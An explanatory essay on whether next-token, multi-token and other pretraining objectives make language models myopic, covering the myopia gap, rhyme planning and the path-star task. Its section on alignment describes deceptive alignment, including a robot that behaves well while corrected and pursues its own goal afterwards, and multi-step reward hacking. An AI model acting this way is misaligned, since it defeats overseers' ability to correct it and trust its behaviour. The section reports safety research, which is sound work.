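# Whether multi-token, sequence-level and non-autoregressive objectives make pretraining less myopic

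## What does it mean to call pretraining myopic?

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and train a neural network to predict it piece by piece, always from what came before. Because each prediction covers only the next piece, some researchers call this training myopic, or short-sighted. Others have devised training objectives in which the network predicts several pieces at once, produces a whole answer, or fills in gaps in a text. Whether any of these makes pretraining less myopic depends on what "myopic" means, and researchers have used the word in at least three ways.

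### Predicting the next token

The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some context, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, use the context "So long and thanks for", after which an imaginary model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training scores the model by its log loss (also called cross-entropy): minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that in fact occurred. If the text goes on with "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 in natural logarithms; if it goes on with "that", the loss is about 2.53. Over a stretch of T predictions, the quantity to minimise is the average

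L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ),

where wₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs from t = 1 to T. Gradient descent does the learning: it works out how L would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights, and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers L.

The next-token loss is less short-sighted than it looks. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the next-token losses add up to minus the log probability of the whole text. A model that minimised this loss would reproduce the distribution of whole documents, including plots that resolve and proofs that reach their conclusions. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) regard this as the most tempting defence of next-token prediction, but an incomplete one, because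 the chain rule guarantees that a perfect next-token predictor exists but not that training will find it.

The model's context also differs between training and use. During training, the context is always the true text, whatever the model predicted earlier. If the model predicts "the" and the text has "all", the next prediction still starts from "So long and thanks for all". This is called teacher forcing. When the model generates text for a user, it samples a token, adds it to the context, and predicts the next token from text that is now partly its own output.

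One common complaint about language models concerns this second phase. If a model has a 0.01 probability of error at each token, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is more than 85 per cent. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this is a failure to execute a plan, and that a model that has learned to plan well could still fail this way. Myopia, if pretraining causes it, is instead a fault in what the model learns.

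### How later predictions shape earlier computation

Almost all large language models are transformers, and one feature of that design complicates the claim that pretraining is myopic. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the network as a row of columns, one for each token position, with each column a stack of 12 to 96 or more processing blocks. The columns form the trunk, which turns the context into an internal state (a long list of numbers) at every position. A small output part called the head then turns the state at a position into probabilities for the next token.

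Attention connects the columns. Each block builds its result from a weighted sum of the states at its own position and all earlier ones, with larger weights where the earlier material is more relevant. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the state at "it" draws heavily on the states at "chicken" and "road", since the pronoun might refer to either. The sum never includes later positions, so the model cannot use the token it has to predict.

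Information in a transformer runs forward, from earlier positions to later ones, and the training signal runs back along the same connections. The loss at position 20 depends in part on the internal states at position 5, so gradient descent adjusts the computation at position 5 to help with the prediction at position 20. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the full gradient as a double sum. The computation at each position receives one term from its own loss and one from every later loss it can affect. The terms from later losses could train a model to "pre-cache", their word for computing something that doesn't help the present prediction but does help a later one. Their alternative hypothesis, "breadcrumbs", is that the computation that best serves the present prediction also happens to serve later ones.

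The same paper gives myopia an exact definition. Let ℓᵢ be the expected loss at position i, and treat it as a function of the weights at work in each position up to i, even though in practice the network uses the same weights everywhere. A model with weights θ* is myopic if θ* is a value of θ that minimises

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ),

where θ fills only the last slot, the one for the current position. In other words, if one holds fixed the way all earlier positions did their work, no other weights would predict the current token better, on average over positions. Ordinary training lets the earlier slots vary as well, and so rewards preparation. Wu and colleagues call the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best unrestricted one the myopia gap. It can be large or close to zero, depending on the architecture and the data.

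### Three senses of the word

This definition captures one thing that people have meant by myopia. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, separates three. (GPT-4 wrote most of the post's text under human direction, and its human author vouches for the result.)

The first is cognitive myopia, in which the model does not think about the future at all. Next-token training discourages this directly, because thinking about the future can help the model predict the next token. For example, to predict the next move in the record of a chess game between strong players, it helps to work out how the opponent would answer and what would follow, several moves deep.

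Value myopia, the second sense, means that only the accuracy of the next prediction counts. Here janus appeals to the way gradients flow through attention, and gives the example of a text that begins "The Eiffel Tower". The next word is almost certainly "is", wherever the tower stands. Yet interpretability research, which examines the internal workings of networks, found that language models begin to recall such facts as soon as the name appears. This is only suggestive evidence that models trade next-token accuracy for help with later tokens, because it doesn't show that early recall made the prediction of "is" any worse. Such a trade-off also requires limited capacity, since a network with unlimited capacity could prepare fully for both. Caspar Oesterheld, commenting on the post, took janus's claim to be about the limited case, where the same intermediate computation has to serve both the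 next token and, say, the twentieth.

The third sense of myopia is consequence-blindness, which means that a model chooses its outputs without regard to their effects. In a post on testing language models for myopia, Murphy and Megan give a hypothetical example in which the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training data. In 9,999 cases it appears in ordinary, varied English sentences, and in one it is followed by a strange string of symbols and then a long run of the letter "a", which is very easy to predict once it has begun. A model that chose words for their effect on its later accuracy would have a reason to produce the strange string far more often than one time in 10,000, whereas a consequence-blind model would match the frequency in the data. Murphy and Megan did not run this test, but said they would be surprised if a plain next-token model such as GPT-3 favored the string in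 this way. janus also argues that pretraining on human text is consequence-blind, because the text exists before the model predicts it.

Oesterheld's comment contains a toy model that distinguishes the second and third senses, which are easy to confuse. A shared component f reads an input x. A small component g₁ uses the output of f to predict a first target, z₁, and another, g₂, uses the output of f together with the true z₁ to predict a second target, z₂. Let z₁ be the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ the one after it, and suppose that g₂ is too weak to compute its answer unaided. Then g₁ could in principle help by encoding extra information in its output. For x = 10, it could output 55.0000000000034 instead of 55, which includes the previous Fibonacci number, 34, so that g₂ would only have to add 55 and 34. Training will not produce this encoding, because the extra decimals count as an error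 in g₁, and teacher forcing gives g₂ the true z₁ rather than g₁'s output.

The shared component f, by contrast, is trained on both losses, and if it is small, training will sacrifice some accuracy on z₁ to improve accuracy on z₂. So f acts as a trunk that supports later predictions, while the outputs built on it are still not trained to account for their own effects.

### Horizon and incentive

The three senses of myopia reduce to two questions about a training objective. The first is how far beyond the next token the model's internal computation carries information about the future. Cognitive and value myopia both concern this, and differ only in whether the foresight is used for the present prediction or a later one. The second, which concerns consequence-blindness, is whether training pushes the model to choose an output for its effect on later text or later loss.

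A chess commentator might have to guess each move of a game before the players make it, and be scored on how many guesses are correct. A good commentator sees far ahead. She may know that one move leads to a long, murky middlegame and another to a simple ending that anyone could predict. If she expects the player to choose the first move, she should still guess it, because her guess doesn't affect the game. She therefore has no incentive to influence the game, however far ahead she sees. If she were playing instead, and were scored on how predictable the game turned out to be, she would have that incentive, even though her foresight would be the same.

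The reverse combination is harder to picture but also possible, which makes behaviour a poor guide to horizon. Murphy and Megan gave language models more than 1,000 prompts that asked for a random choice between options, typically a toxic statement labelled A and a friendly one labelled B. Three of four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned mostly on human demonstrations and highly rated outputs, clearly favoured the label of the friendly option; the original GPT-3 models did not. The InstructGPT models might have shown foresight, avoiding "A" because of what they would have to write next. Murphy and Megan later noticed that the models might instead have learned to avoid any label next to offensive words in the prompt, which requires no anticipation of what comes after the label.

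Writers in this literature use "myopic" in different senses. Murphy and Megan call a language model myopic if everything it has learned serves only to reduce the loss on the next token, however much modelling of the future that involves. A system that foresees a whole chess game in order to predict the next move is myopic by their definition, though far from myopic in the cognitive sense. Some disputes about whether language models are myopic are only about which definition to use.

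### Why alignment researchers cared

The interest in myopia came from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A central worry in the field is deceptive alignment, in which a system with some other goal behaves well during training to keep that goal and act on it later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates this with a robot on a small grid. Its designers want it to go to corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B. The task runs five times, and the designers correct mistakes only during the first two runs. A robot that heads for B immediately is retrained and reaches B only once, while one that goes to A for the first two runs reaches B in the remaining three. The deception works only because the robot's goal spans several runs, so the paper's first condition for deceptive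 alignment is that the system has an objective that extends across updates to its weights. The system must also understand that training is selecting it for something, and expect the threat of modification to end.

Removing the first condition removes the motive. evhub (2019) hoped for this in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, which described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the current question. Such an agent has nothing to gain from cooperating now and defecting later. In the comments on the post, evhub added that myopia could even help performance. For example, if a model is trained to imitate a human who consults that same model, a far-sighted model might give the human a blank page because an unaided human is easier to predict, while a myopic model would simply imitate the human.

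Nobody in this debate, including evhub, thought myopia was sufficient for safety. One commenter, abramdemski, objected that a system with a one-second horizon would still seize all the world's resources in half a second if that served its goal. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a subtler difficulty, using the example of a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes away 10 later. An agent that cares only about the present should press it. But suppose the penalty falls on every step after the thousandth, and the agent does not know which step it is at. If it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past the thousandth, not pressing looks better even though it cares only about the present. Similarly, a system unsure whether it is still in training might behave deceptively without caring about the future.

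janus also warns that a myopic training goal does not guarantee a myopic model, and that even a perfectly consequence-blind predictor will write out power-seeking actions when it predicts power-seeking people. Despite these limits, the idea is still in use. Google DeepMind's *MONA* (2025) combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval to keep agents from learning multi-step reward hacks that their overseers cannot detect.

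The safety argument leans on the incentive much more than on the horizon. A model that could not anticipate anything would be safe in a way, and nearly useless. A consequence-blind model gives up no ability in principle, since it can learn to predict any behaviour whatever. If that is right, an objective that lengthens the horizon may be harmless in this respect so long as it leaves the incentive alone, and each departure from plain next-token training needs checking on both counts. Five families of objective are candidates:

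- Multi-token prediction adds extra heads to the trunk, which predict tokens two or more places ahead from the same position.
- Teacherless training, which Bachmann and Nagarajan tested as a remedy for failures of planning, has the model predict every token of an answer from the prompt alone, with dummy tokens where the true answer would otherwise stand in the input.
- Belief-state objectives train the model towards an internal state that holds everything in the past that is relevant to the whole future.
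- Masked diffusion models learn to restore randomly hidden tokens, and write by filling in a masked text over several steps.
- Sequence-level losses score a whole stretch of text at once, in some versions a stretch that the model itself has generated.

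## How far ahead does ordinary next-token training already look?

Any claim that a new objective makes a model look further ahead needs ordinary next-token training as a baseline, because that training already encourages a model to take later tokens into account. Determining how far the model looks ahead requires both mathematical analysis of what the loss rewards and empirical study of what trained networks compute.

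### What perfect next-token prediction requires

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple case in which the right next token depends on a later noun. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, test language models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next token is the article. Suppose, with invented figures, that such text continues with "an accountant" 60 per cent of the time, "a bookkeeper" 30 per cent and "an auditor" 10 per cent, and that each word is one token. A perfect next-token predictor gives "an" a probability of 0.7, the sum over the two continuations that begin with it. Once "an" is in the context, the predictor gives "accountant" a probability of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857.

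If the actual text is "an accountant", the two log losses are 0.357 and 0.154. By the chain rule, they add up to 0.511, which is −log 0.6, the loss on the whole phrase.

A model that ignored the upcoming noun and went by the general frequency of the articles, say 0.85 for "a" and 0.15 for "an", would have an average loss of about 1.38 on the article, compared with 0.61 for the perfect predictor. This extra loss falls on the very next token, so next-token training alone is enough to reward foresight in this case.

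The same arithmetic lets a next-token model predict later tokens. The probability that the second word will be "accountant" is 0.7 × 0.857 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6, summed over the possible first words. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) applies this sum to trained transformers and reports that the predictions improve with scale. Larger models concentrate their next-token probabilities on fewer options, so there are fewer branches to add up.

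### A sum over futures inside every score

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) turns the point about articles into an exact equation. The paper compares energy-based models with the usual autoregressive ones. An energy-based model gives each complete response a single score R and makes the response's probability proportional to exp(R). It looks ahead by construction because it scores only complete responses. An autoregressive model gives each possible next token y a score q(s, y) in the context s and makes the token's probability proportional to exp(q).

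Now split R into immediate scores r(s, y), one for each token of the response. Blondel and colleagues prove that every energy-based model then corresponds to exactly one autoregressive model with the same distribution over responses, and that its scores satisfy

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y), where V(s) = log Σ exp q(s, y′).

Here s + y is the context with y added, and the sum runs over every possible next token y′. If y ends the response, the V term drops out. Each q inside V contains another V, so expanding the recursion gives the logarithm of a sum over all possible ways to finish the response. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, this formula is called the soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation, while the soft version counts every continuation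 in proportion to its weight.

To see how this works, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response is exactly two tokens long. As a first token, A scores 1 and B scores 0. After A, both tokens score 0. After B, A scores 3 and B scores 0.

| Response | Total score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| A B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| B A | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 |
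| B B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

On immediate scores alone, A is the more likely opening, with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. Adding V reverses this. After A, V is log(1 + 1) = 0.69, which gives A a score of 1.69. After B, V is log(e³ + 1) = 3.05, which gives B a score of 3.05. The probability of opening with B is then 0.80, which equals the combined probability of the two responses in the table that begin with B, so this single next-token step reflects the scores of whole responses.

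Pretraining supplies only text, not the scores r. Blondel and colleagues show that the lowest possible next-token loss under teacher forcing equals the lowest possible loss of a model that scores whole sequences, and that the q that reaches this minimum implicitly contains V. They also trained both kinds of model with vocabularies and sequence lengths small enough to compute every sum exactly. The loss curves stayed close throughout training and converged to the same value.

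In pretraining, V, which reinforcement learning calls a value, measures the total weight that the training text puts on a token's continuations. It doesn't represent a preference of the model for some futures over others, and it doesn't depend on how easy the continuations are to predict. A branch with one continuation of weight 2 and a branch with two continuations of weight 1 each both have V = log 2, though the outcome is certain in the first and a coin toss in the second. A perfect next-token predictor therefore takes full account of what can follow each token, without favouring predictable text.

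The theorem concerns ideal functions, in effect a table with a separate entry for every context. For real networks, Blondel and colleagues show that the divergence between the two distributions over responses is at most 2T times the largest error in any next-token score, where T is the maximum length. With T = 100 and errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 2, which is a weak guarantee. They also show that some transformer approximates the right q arbitrarily closely, provided that its internal states grow with the vocabulary.

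Gradient descent may not find such a network. Computing V explicitly means summing over every possible response, and with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens. A trained network has to approximate that sum from the context alone, in a fixed number of blocks. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and answer Bachmann and Nagarajan's criticism of next-token training by attributing the problem to reaching the minimum rather than to the objective. Bachmann and Nagarajan do not dispute that the minimum exists, so the two sides mostly disagree about whether to blame the objective when training fails to reach it.

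### Cutting the signal from later losses

Wu and colleagues measured how much ordinary training depends on the gradient that runs from later losses back to earlier positions. They used the smallest GPT-2 architecture, which has 124 million parameters, and trained on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. They trained one model normally and blocked this gradient in another. This myopic model could still use its internal states from earlier positions, but training had not shaped those states to help with later predictions.

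The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and a third model with no access to past states 5.33. Access to the past therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction. On this evidence, most of what earlier positions pass on is a by-product of predicting their own next tokens, which is the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Wu and colleagues also trained a fresh network that used the ordinary model's past states but was optimized only for the present prediction. It reached 3.26, so helping later predictions raised the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02 per token.

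Transformers can learn to compute information for later tokens when the data make it useful. In an artificial task, the target at each position was usually just the current input, but with probability p it was a sum of sines of the ten inputs before it. The sine of an input is therefore useful only for later targets, and with p = 0.01 there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them will include it. Ordinary training still produced a network that computed the sine in advance, with a normalised loss of 0.096. The myopic network had a loss of 1.10, only slightly better than the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero.

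The gap in ordinary language also grew with model size, widening steadily from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters across the Pythia models, a family built for research. Those runs started from checkpoints that had already been pretrained in the ordinary way and again used passages of 64 tokens, so they provide little evidence about long documents or about models as large as those companies now deploy.

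### Planned rhymes

Rhyming verse tests foresight over a greater distance, because the first line of a couplet fixes the sound that the second must end on. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic says the researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word, without much forethought.

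The researchers built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million features, components that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before the second line had begun. To test whether these features affected the output, the researchers suppressed them and added one for "green", at one position after another. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline. The plan also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like", and with "rabbit" suppressed the model worded the line to end in "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70 per cent of the time.

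Lindsey and colleagues present this as proof that planning occurs, but don't claim that it is typical. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, and say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had further training after pretraining, so the result alone cannot show what next-token prediction produces.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, largely fill that gap. They tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models, which have had pretraining only. They averaged a model's internal state at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added the difference, multiplied by 1.5, to the state at a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one. When the researchers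 steered Gemma2 9B, an open model from Google, from "-ing" towards "-ight", the ending of one line changed from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the models plan for the rhyme while writing the line, rather than only looking back at the changed sound when they reach the end. They took second lines the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the same model supply a new ending. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would allow, so the line itself must have been leading up to the rhyme. Similarly, on questions answered with a single noun, steering a model towards a noun that starts with a consonant made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun appeared. Base models also showed these effects, but more weakly than models with instruction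 tuning (further training to follow requests).

Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word and to write a context that suits it. Being able to read a future token off an internal state is not enough, because this would be easy even for a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which has no need to plan.

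They applied this standard to the Qwen-3 family of open models. On prompts that call for "an", such as the one about financial records, the smallest two models always answered "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model answered correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. Setting its "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying such features by five made "an" more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Some of the smaller models could work out how many dogs were left in a story but still wrote "there are 1 dog". On rhyming couplets, however, even large Qwen-3 models often chose a rhyme early but rarely shaped the line to lead up to it.

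In models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, the small end of the range, Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, could not find the plan at the newline. Adding a rhyme word's feature there made the models start the new line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin then replaced the newline's entire internal state, at every layer, with the state from a near-identical poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interprets these results as limiting the original finding rather than refuting it.

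It also agrees with what Maar and colleagues found. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all their models, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Small models seem to keep the information at the rhyming word and retrieve it by attention when it is needed. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads (units that copy information between positions) read from both places, and they accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets.

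### Reading future tokens out of a next-token model

Other researchers have asked how much information about future tokens they can extract from a next-token model, whether or not the model uses it. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found that a single internal state carries some information about tokens beyond the next. This information was easiest to recover from the middle layers, whereas information about the next token peaked at the last layer, just before the head. The range of future tokens that the trunk represents apparently narrows somewhat towards the output.

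In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave a pretrained model the question "what is two plus two?" followed by meaningless placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the token that the model would have generated there was among its 200 highest-scoring candidates. To strengthen this faint signal, they froze a model of 8 billion parameters, added special mask tokens to the end of the text, and trained small added components to predict the tokens the model would go on to generate. A small sampling module then picked tokens that fit together. Because the added components were active only at the mask tokens, the model's ordinary next-token predictions did not change.

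With eight masks the system can propose up to nine tokens per step. The frozen model's own next-token predictions then check the proposals, and the system keeps only those that match. The average number of tokens kept per step therefore shows how far ahead the model's own output can be guessed:

| Type of text | Benchmark | Tokens kept per step |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | HumanEval | 5.35 |
| Mathematics | GSM8k | 5.22 |
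| Chat | AlpacaEval | 2.52 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 2.38 |
| Knowledge | PopQA | 1.91 |

The added components worked reasonably well even at rank 1, the smallest possible size. Samragh and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already contains substantial knowledge of future tokens, which a little training can organise. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) obtains several future tokens from frozen models without any training, using only mask tokens.

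These experiments measure what a model can predict without seeing the tokens in between. That is more than it predicts while writing, because each mask passes through the whole network and adds computation that normal use doesn't include. The figures also depend heavily on the text. The same model looks almost three times as far ahead in code as in trivia, presumably because syntax and convention determine much of a program.

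### A short horizon in chains of thought

The strongest evidence for short-sightedness comes from reasoning. Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small probes on the internal state at one token of such a chain to predict the final answer, the tokens that follow, and the length of the reasoning. They used twelve kinds of task and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. They regard the second model as an upper bound because its reasoning was shorter and more decisive.

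One task was parity, in which the model counts through a list and then answers whether a given digit occurs an even or an odd number of times. After the second-to-last digit, the probe predicted the answer no better than chance, scoring 0.51 for both models. After the last digit, it scored 0.97 for the specially trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. The last digit was already visible in the prompt, but the probe gave no evidence that either model had taken it into account before reaching it in the count.

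Predictions of the text itself lost accuracy almost as quickly. In the specially trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the true token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but not for later ones. Highly structured tasks such as parity, where one line of reasoning looks much like the next, were exceptions. The length of the reasoning was also hard to predict, except on tasks where the length of the input determines it.

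On questions of knowledge and common sense, by contrast, the probe could often predict the final answer from the first few tokens of the chain. Xu and colleagues call this early guess a gist, because it was less accurate than the answer the model gave when made to skip the reasoning. They could still use it to cut the reasoning short and let Qwen3-32B answer directly when the early signal was confident. This avoided the chain of thought on 16.2 per cent of common-sense questions and on none of the parity problems, while average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

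### How these findings fit together

The number of tokens is a poor measure of how hard it is to look ahead, which partly explains why a model can plan a rhyme a whole line ahead but fail to anticipate the result of counting one more digit. "Rabbit" comes several tokens after the newline, but finding it takes little computation because the word has to sound like "grab it" and go with a carrot. The parity of a long list depends on every digit, and a transformer with a fixed number of blocks struggles to compute it in a single forward pass. Without a chain of thought, the models that Xu and colleagues tested performed close to chance.

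That explains why the answer is missing at the start of the chain, but not why it is still missing one digit from the end. While the model is writing its count for one digit, knowing the final answer would not help it predict the next word, and it will have the answer a moment later anyway. By contrast, the noun after "a" or "an" and the rhyme word after "like a" both affect which words should come before them. We would expect this difference from the chain-rule argument, since the next-token loss directly rewards foresight wherever the next token depends on what comes later.

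Planned rhymes are compatible with the small myopia gap. A plan that helps predict the words leading up to the rhyme improves present predictions, so it could form even if the gradient from later losses were blocked. The plan at the newline is harder to explain this way, since "rabbit" does little to predict "His". It looks more like pre-caching, which Wu and colleagues found to increase with scale. Settling this would require training a large model with that gradient blocked and checking whether it still represents planned rhymes at the newline.

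The results of the Apple experiments and the probes are more similar than the two papers' titles suggest. Both methods can recover future tokens some way ahead when the text has a rigid structure, but only about two tokens ahead when it does not. The methods measure different things, though, because a probe reads one existing internal state, while a mask token gives the network another full pass of computation. Neither method shows whether the model uses the information, and only interventions like those on the rhymes can test that.

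### What another objective could still change

By the chain rule, next-token loss is already minimized by the true distribution of whole documents, so no other objective fit to the same text can have a better ideal model. A different objective can still change what a network learns in practice, how it uses its capacity, and what its internal state contains.

Two objectives can share a minimum but differ in how hard it is to reach. In ordinary next-token training, a model learns that "an" depends on "accountant" only through its errors on the article, and a small model can do fairly well by learning just that "a" is more common. If the model also had to predict the noun from the position before the article, the error on the noun would train that position directly. This direct training matters most where next-token training gets stuck, as it does on the graph problem Bachmann and Nagarajan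 used to make their case.

Under the ordinary loss, later predictions already compete with the present one for the same network's capacity. The 0.02 that GPT-2 lost shows that this competition was mild at a small scale. Extra losses on future tokens would give later predictions more weight, which could hurt performance. When Samragh and colleagues let their added components act at ordinary positions as well, the next-token loss rose during training and accuracy on a science benchmark fell sharply. Their model had already been fine-tuned and was sensitive to any further training, so this result may overstate the harm to a model that learns both tasks from the beginning.

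Next-token training requires only that information be accessible when a prediction needs it. Attention can read any earlier position, so no single internal state has to hold everything that matters for the rest of the text. For example, the small models rhyme correctly even though their state at the newline contains nothing about the rhyme. An objective that trains a belief state, a single state sufficient for predicting the rest of the text, would not allow this. It could change what a state contains even in a model whose next-token predictions were already perfect.

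## When does next-token training fail to learn to look ahead?

Next-token training rewards looking ahead, but gradient descent does not always find a model that does it. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task on which it fails, though a child could solve the task by tracing with a finger. Much of the dispute over next-token training is about why models fail at this task and whether anything in ordinary text resembles it.

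### The path-star task

A path-star graph has one node at its centre and several paths of equal length leading away from it, which never meet again. Suppose the centre is node 7 and three paths leave it:

- 7 → 3 → 9 → 1
- 7 → 5 → 2 → 8
- 7 → 6 → 4 → 10

The model's prompt lists the graph's nine edges in random order, for example 2→8, 7→3, 6→4, 9→1, 7→5, 4→10, 3→9, 7→6, 5→2, and then gives the start node, 7, and a goal node, such as 8. The model has to write the path from start to goal, which here is 7, 5, 2, 8. Each new problem has new node numbers and a new order of edges, so remembering particular nodes doesn't help.

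Working backwards from 8 is easier than following every path outwards until one reaches it. Only one edge ends at 8, and it comes from 2. The only edge that ends at 2 comes from 5, which is attached to the centre. But the answer has to begin at the centre, so the model must trace this route internally before it writes the 5.

### The Clever Hans cheat

Under teacher forcing, the simplest rules that a model could learn for this example are these:

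| Token to predict | Context ends with | Simplest rule | Loss under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | the prompt | copy the start node | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | guess among the three edges that begin at 7 | log 3 = 1.10 |
| 2 | 5 | copy the end of the only edge that begins at 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | copy the end of the only edge that begins at 2 | 0 |

A model that spread its probability evenly over all ten nodes would have a total loss of 4 × log 10, or 9.21. The rules in the table reduce this by 88 per cent, to 1.10, without using the goal.

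Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying of later nodes the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was stopping when it noticed its trainer's involuntary cues. In the path-star task, the cue is the previous node of the true path, which teacher forcing reveals. More data does not remove the cheat, because the cheat fits every possible example.

### Why the first node is so hard

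Once the model has learned to copy 2 and 8, only the loss on the 5 still trains it to find the route back from the goal. Losses on later tokens could in principle train earlier positions to prepare for them, but the losses on 2 and 8 are already close to zero, so they pass back almost no gradient.

This remaining signal gives no credit for partial progress. To find the first node, the model must chain several operations, each of which looks up the node before the current one. If it gets any of them wrong, it ends up at an arbitrary node and its guess is no better than before. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, there are 10,000 combinations, and only one lowers the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore argue that finding the right combination takes time exponential in the length of the path. They don't offer this as a full proof, and they list exceptions. For instance,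 a model already inclined to repeat one operation at every step would have only ten possibilities to try.

A model can learn to choose between "a" and "an" gradually, because even a rough prediction of the coming noun can slightly improve its guess at the article, and gradient descent can build on small improvements. In the path-star task, however, tracing the route from 8 back to 2 and stopping there does not help it predict whether the path starts with 3, 5 or 6.

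The first node is hard to learn even without the cheat. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict the first node alone, with the rest of the path removed, and it did about as well as guessing, scoring 50.2 per cent with two paths and 18.9 per cent with five. So the cheat hurts by removing the training signal from the later tokens, which might otherwise have helped the model learn the first node, rather than by distracting the model.

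### The experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large with 36 layers, and Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node numbers drawn from 100 possibilities, and was then tested on new graphs of the same shape, so unfamiliar sizes could not explain a failure. The models trained from scratch made up to 500 passes through the data.

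These are the percentages of complete paths that GPT-2 Large got right, with two alternative training methods for comparison. Path length includes the centre.

| Graph | Chance | Next-token | Teacherless | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
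| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, accuracy stays near 1/d, where d is the number of paths. The other two models also scored near 1/d, except on the graph with 20 paths, where they got nothing right. On most graphs the models reached perfect accuracy on their training examples, but only by memorising the first nodes.

To check that the models had learned the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan started them on a randomly chosen path. In the example, they might put 3 after the 7 while the goal remains 8. A model that relied on copying would continue with 9 and 1, and never reach the goal. The models followed the path they were started on in 96 to 100 per cent of cases on every graph except the one with 20 paths, which they had trouble fitting even in training.

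A related experiment separates this failure from errors that accumulate during generation. When the researchers supplied the correct first node, the small transformer completed the path almost perfectly, even on paths of 40 nodes, so the whole failure lies in choosing that first node. A program that catches mistakes and lets the model try again can help a model that only occasionally picks the wrong step, but here the model's choice of first node is no better than a random guess.

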